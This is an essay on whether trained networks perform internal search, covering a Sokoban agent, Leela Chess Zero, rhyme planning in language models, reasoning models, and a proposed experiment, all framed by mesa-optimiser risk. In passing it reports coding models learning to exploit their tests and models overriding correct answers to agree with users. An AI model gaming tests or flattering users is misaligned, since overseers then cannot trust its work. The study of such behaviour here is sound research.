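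Guez and colleagues then made the trained network wait for up to ten steps before its first move. It solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. Extra time should help a network that searches but not one that only looks up stored answers, so this was tentative evidence of planning. But they had deliberately defined planning by an agent's behaviour, and their results did not show how the network produced that behaviour.

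Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design. For each square, their probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

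The agent therefore acts on these plans. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps, and the ability to benefit from waiting appeared during training at about the same time as the plans. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting of individual levels in which it seems to give up a blocked route for a longer one or reassign boxes to different targets.

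Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at first doubted that such a network searches. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they used a definition of search much like that of Hubinger and colleagues, and found plans that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to circle to give itself more time to plan.

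However, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigned each plan a value or held two plans at once. The waiting time a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

A year later, several of the same researchers came to the opposite conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the planning procedure from the network's parameters. For each direction, the network has several grids of numbers laid out like the board. A high number on a square means a box there will go in that direction.

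1. The network raises the numbers next to boxes and targets, which starts short pieces of route.
2. Learned filters extend each piece a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one is left.

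To test this account, the researchers wiped the information from earlier steps that the network had stored in the 59 grids that carry plans. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes weaken each other, both stayed active. They found the same kinds of filter in four other networks they had trained separately.

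This network has candidate routes, a partial model of what each push does, and a way of choosing. Its evaluator is harder to identify because the same numbers represent a route and determine how strongly it competes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a value function and conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser. Whether it meets the 2019 definition depends on how one reads "explicitly represented". Anyone who knows the network's encoding can see how targets and walls raise and lower the numbers, but no part of the network takes a finished route and returns a score.

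The agent's internal objective also differs slightly from the reward, though in this case the difference is harmless. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the numbers don't record route length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and the researchers made it take the longer one.

The short criterion makes this way of planning possible, because the board marks the squares where the boxes must end up and the network can work backwards from those squares. A network writing a story can also pick an ending and work backwards from it, but its input doesn't specify which endings are good.

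### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program in which a neural network guides a tree search. The network outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of who will win. Training adjusts the move probabilities to match how often the tree search visited each move, so the network is a clear case of an amortised policy. The studies below mostly examine the network without the tree search.

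For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to this checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect that choice.

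The researchers tested this by replacing the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing those for the square where the later move lands typically had an effect large enough to cut the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had altered, the most sensitive other square had less than a third of that effect on the log odds. A probe also identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Attention heads* are the parts of a transformer that carry information between parts of its input, in this case between squares. Setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero, in one of these heads, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*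 (2025), a follow-up on the same network, identified further heads involved in look-ahead.

The network therefore represents at least one future move and uses it. But these tests cover only the correct line of play, so they don't show whether the network compares that line with others. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position.

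The look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which some middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead appeared to work normally in these puzzles, but 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

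For positions where the network chose the wrong move, Sandmann and colleagues compared its prediction of the winner after that move with its prediction after the right move. It rated the right move higher in 97.0% of cases, so a search over just these two moves, using the network's own evaluator, would almost always have chosen correctly. Either the network does not make this comparison in a single pass, or it does not act on the result.

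The training objective didn't cause these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that supplies the training answers, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. They attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play, which suits most training games but is wrong in these puzzles. Chess has a compact objective, and this network has look-ahead and a very good evaluator, yet its moves still sometimes follow a rule of thumb.

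A full search may be hard for a transformer because, as NicholasKees and janus point out, training would have to build a separate copy of the evaluator for each stage at which a single pass used it. The Sokoban network runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can reuse one set of filters. Since both games have short criteria, this difference in design may be why researchers have found more of the parts of a search in Sokoban than in chess.

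### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends with it. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into two stages. If the first line of a couplet ends in "night", forward planning means that the model represents a rhyme such as "light" at the end of that line. In backward planning, the model uses this rhyme to choose the earlier words in the second line, for instance by mentioning a lamp. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

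*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the forward stage in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. When the researchers suppressed the original rhyme at the end of the first line and inserted another, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters tended to end the second line with the new rhyme. If the models had also planned backwards, the middle of the new line should have made the new rhyme more likely, but they were just as likely to produce it after the middle of the original line. When the researchers kept the new middle but stopped intervening, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% after the original middle.

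Other studies disagree about where the plan is, or whether there is one. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the second rhyme word and found that they worked well on the line break between the two lines. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, this advantage was clear only in the largest model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) intervened at the line break and could not reproduce the planning there. The inserted word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, but the rhyme at the end never changed to the intended one under any of six ways of counting.

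These results can be reconciled if the line break carries information about the rhyme that the models don't use, perhaps because they get it from the last word of the first line. The conflict may also come from differences in the models and methods. Probes alone can't resolve it, because they detect whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

Even the positive results don't demonstrate search. A model that settles on "light" and writes towards it has a target, but none of these experiments shows that it scores "light" against alternatives such as "bright" and "sight". Finding a rhyme is also a compact problem within the larger task of writing a poem, so a model that plans its rhymes need not have any way to search for a good poem.

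Some evidence also suggests that language models contain judgements they don't act on. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the right answer can be read from a model's middle layers, but later layers replace it with one that repeats false examples or agrees with the user. Beigi and colleagues' coding models became better at judging whether a solution was correct before they began to exploit the tests. These models seem to have some of what an evaluator needs, but the results don't show that they use it to choose among candidates within a forward pass.

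### Reasoning written out as text

A reasoning model writes a series of intermediate steps before it answers. Asked how a detective story should end, it might propose the butler as the culprit, reject him because readers will guess him, try the victim's sister, reject her because she was abroad in chapter two, and settle on the doctor. This is a search, because the text contains three candidates, predictions about them, and verdicts that lead to a choice. The o3 transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected has the same form.

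Whether the search is internal depends on what counts as the system. A single forward pass produces one token and may not compare any options, but if the system includes the text the model has written so far, the whole search happens inside it. This broader definition is more useful for judging risk, because developers deploy the whole process and people receive its final answer.

The 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the transcript of the story can contain one for alibis but not for surprise. The objection that rules out the sister nearly states its standard, which is that someone who was abroad can't have committed a murder in the house. The other objection, "Readers will guess him", gives only a verdict. The standard behind it is in the model's parameters and may need a very long description.

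The model's written judgement may not determine its choice, either. One could test this by changing "readers will guess him" to "readers will never guess him" and letting the model continue. If it still rejects the butler, either it has evaluated him again or the written words had little effect on the choice.

Writing lets a transformer apply the same evaluator to one candidate after another, but it does not supply the evaluator. Sandmann and colleagues adopt a description of reasoning models as policies that guide a search over possible chains of thought, in which training then reinforces the chains that succeed. A short program can often check which chains succeeded in mathematics, but developers need a learned model to judge a detective story.

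Training can later move the search from the text into the network's parameters. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studied how networks can absorb written reasoning in this way. Answers then take less computation to produce, and networks were able to learn some tasks that seem hard to learn directly. One of the paper's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program. Training taught the network to imitate the moves recommended by a tree search, and the improved network then made the next round of search stronger.

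A network trained in this way could learn to answer directly, to run a compressed form of the search, or to do some of each. Leela's training follows the same pattern, and its network has both look-ahead and learned preferences about which moves are safe. A reasoning model that learned to plot stories without writing out its steps might likewise do some of the comparing internally, where people could not follow it by reading the text.

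### Why the comparison between games and language is unreliable

Researchers have so far found more of the components of search in networks trained on games than in language models. This is consistent with the claim that search needs a compact objective, but also with several other explanations.

| | Sokoban network | Chess network | Language models writing couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion studied | Every box on a target | Checkmate, or a winning position | Rhyme |
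| Parameters | 1.29 million | 109 million | Up to 32 billion |
| Training | Reward from play | Imitating a tree search | Mainly predicting text |
| Reuses its layers before it acts | Yes | No | Only from one token to the next |
| Several candidates | Two competing routes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Predicted consequences | Yes | Yes | A coming rhyme, in some studies |
| Evaluator | Merged with the plan | Separate, and sometimes contradicted by the move | Not shown |
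| Gain from extra time | About 5% more levels | Only with the tree search | Not shown |

The criterion is short in all three columns, though they differ in almost everything else. The rhyme studies therefore can't show what happens when the criterion is long. To find out, researchers would have to look for a comparison of whole stories or whole rulings by overall quality.

Such a search would also be much harder to detect. In both games, each square of the board has its own place in the network, and researchers know the right solution in advance, so they can look for a rook on a specific square, such as h4. Nobody knows what the activations for "a duller ending that the model rejected" should look like. NicholasKees and janus add that a model might search through constraints instead of complete answers, as chess players do when they look for threats, and that a researcher who looked only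 for rejected drafts would miss this.

Tasks also differ in whether they need search. An agent that acts before it has a plan is likely to do badly at Sokoban, whereas a fluent model may find an acceptable rhyme without comparing several. If a couplet-writing network turned out not to search, this could be because its first candidate is usually good enough.

### A test that changes only the criterion

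A fair test would change only the length of the criterion, keeping the network, the training and the number of candidates the same. The experiment proposed below adapts the SHA-256 string game for this purpose.

Each round starts with a random string of 64 bits. The network chooses six letters, each A or B, which gives 64 possible sequences. Each letter scrambles the string by a fixed rule simple enough for the network to learn. A sequence works if the last 16 bits of the result meet a criterion. The experimenters keep only the starting strings for which exactly one sequence works (about 37%, if the scrambling behaves randomly), so a random guess succeeds 1.6% of the time and trying sequences in turn takes 32.5 attempts on average.

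Each criterion accepts 1,024 of the 65,536 possible endings, but the criteria differ in how many bits it takes to describe them. The shortest requires the first six of the ending's 16 bits to be 1, and describing it takes perhaps 30 bits. A middle one accepts 32 randomly chosen patterns for the first eleven bits and takes about 230 bits to describe. The longest is a list of 1,024 randomly chosen endings and takes about 7,600.

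The network also needs a way to succeed without searching, or the test would only show whether it can learn the game. The experimenters can therefore print one of 300 code numbers next to each string. Each code always goes with the same winning letters, so a network can succeed by memorising a table of 300 × 6 = 1,800 bits. If the search procedure and the scrambling rule together take 500 bits, a network that searches needs about 530 bits with the shortest criterion, 730 with the middle one and 8,100 with the longest. If training favours short programs, it should produce search in the first two cases and the table in the third.

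After training, the experimenters remove the codes. A network that relied on the table drops to 1.6%, while one that learned to search keeps winning. They can then check the mechanism directly. Probes should be able to read the endings of sequences the network did not choose. If the experimenters change one of those endings so that it counts as accepted, the network should switch to the letters that lead to it.

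Gradient descent might learn the table in every case, because a table is easier to build in small steps. The experimenters could then add codes, which makes the table longer (180,000 bits for 30,000 codes), until the networks begin to search. If the case against search is right, networks with longer criteria should need more codes before they begin to search. If only the variety of situations matters, the number of codes needed should be the same for every criterion.

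The experiment needs extra versions to address weaknesses in its design. A long list takes more examples to learn as well as more space to store, so some networks should learn to judge single strings before they play. If they then search as readily with the long list as with the short rule, the obstacle was learning the evaluator rather than using it. Another version could separate length from running time by using a criterion that is short but slow, such as scrambling the string fifty more times before checking six bits. The scrambling must also be irregular enough that no formula leads from the short rule straight to the winning letters.

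Guez and colleagues ran half of a comparable experiment by training networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 Sokoban levels while keeping the criterion the same. With 10,000 levels, the larger network did 6.5% worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on, and the smaller network did 33.5% worse. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on their training levels. These figures measure how well the networks solved levels, not whether they searched.

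Researchers already have the tools to test whether networks still plan when the objective is less compact. They could train Sokoban networks with a list of which box may go on which target, lengthen the list from one network to the next, and use Bush and colleagues' probes to check whether the plans are still there. The list would have to leave the number of possible routes roughly unchanged, because a rule that forbids most pairings would also make the puzzles easier to search.
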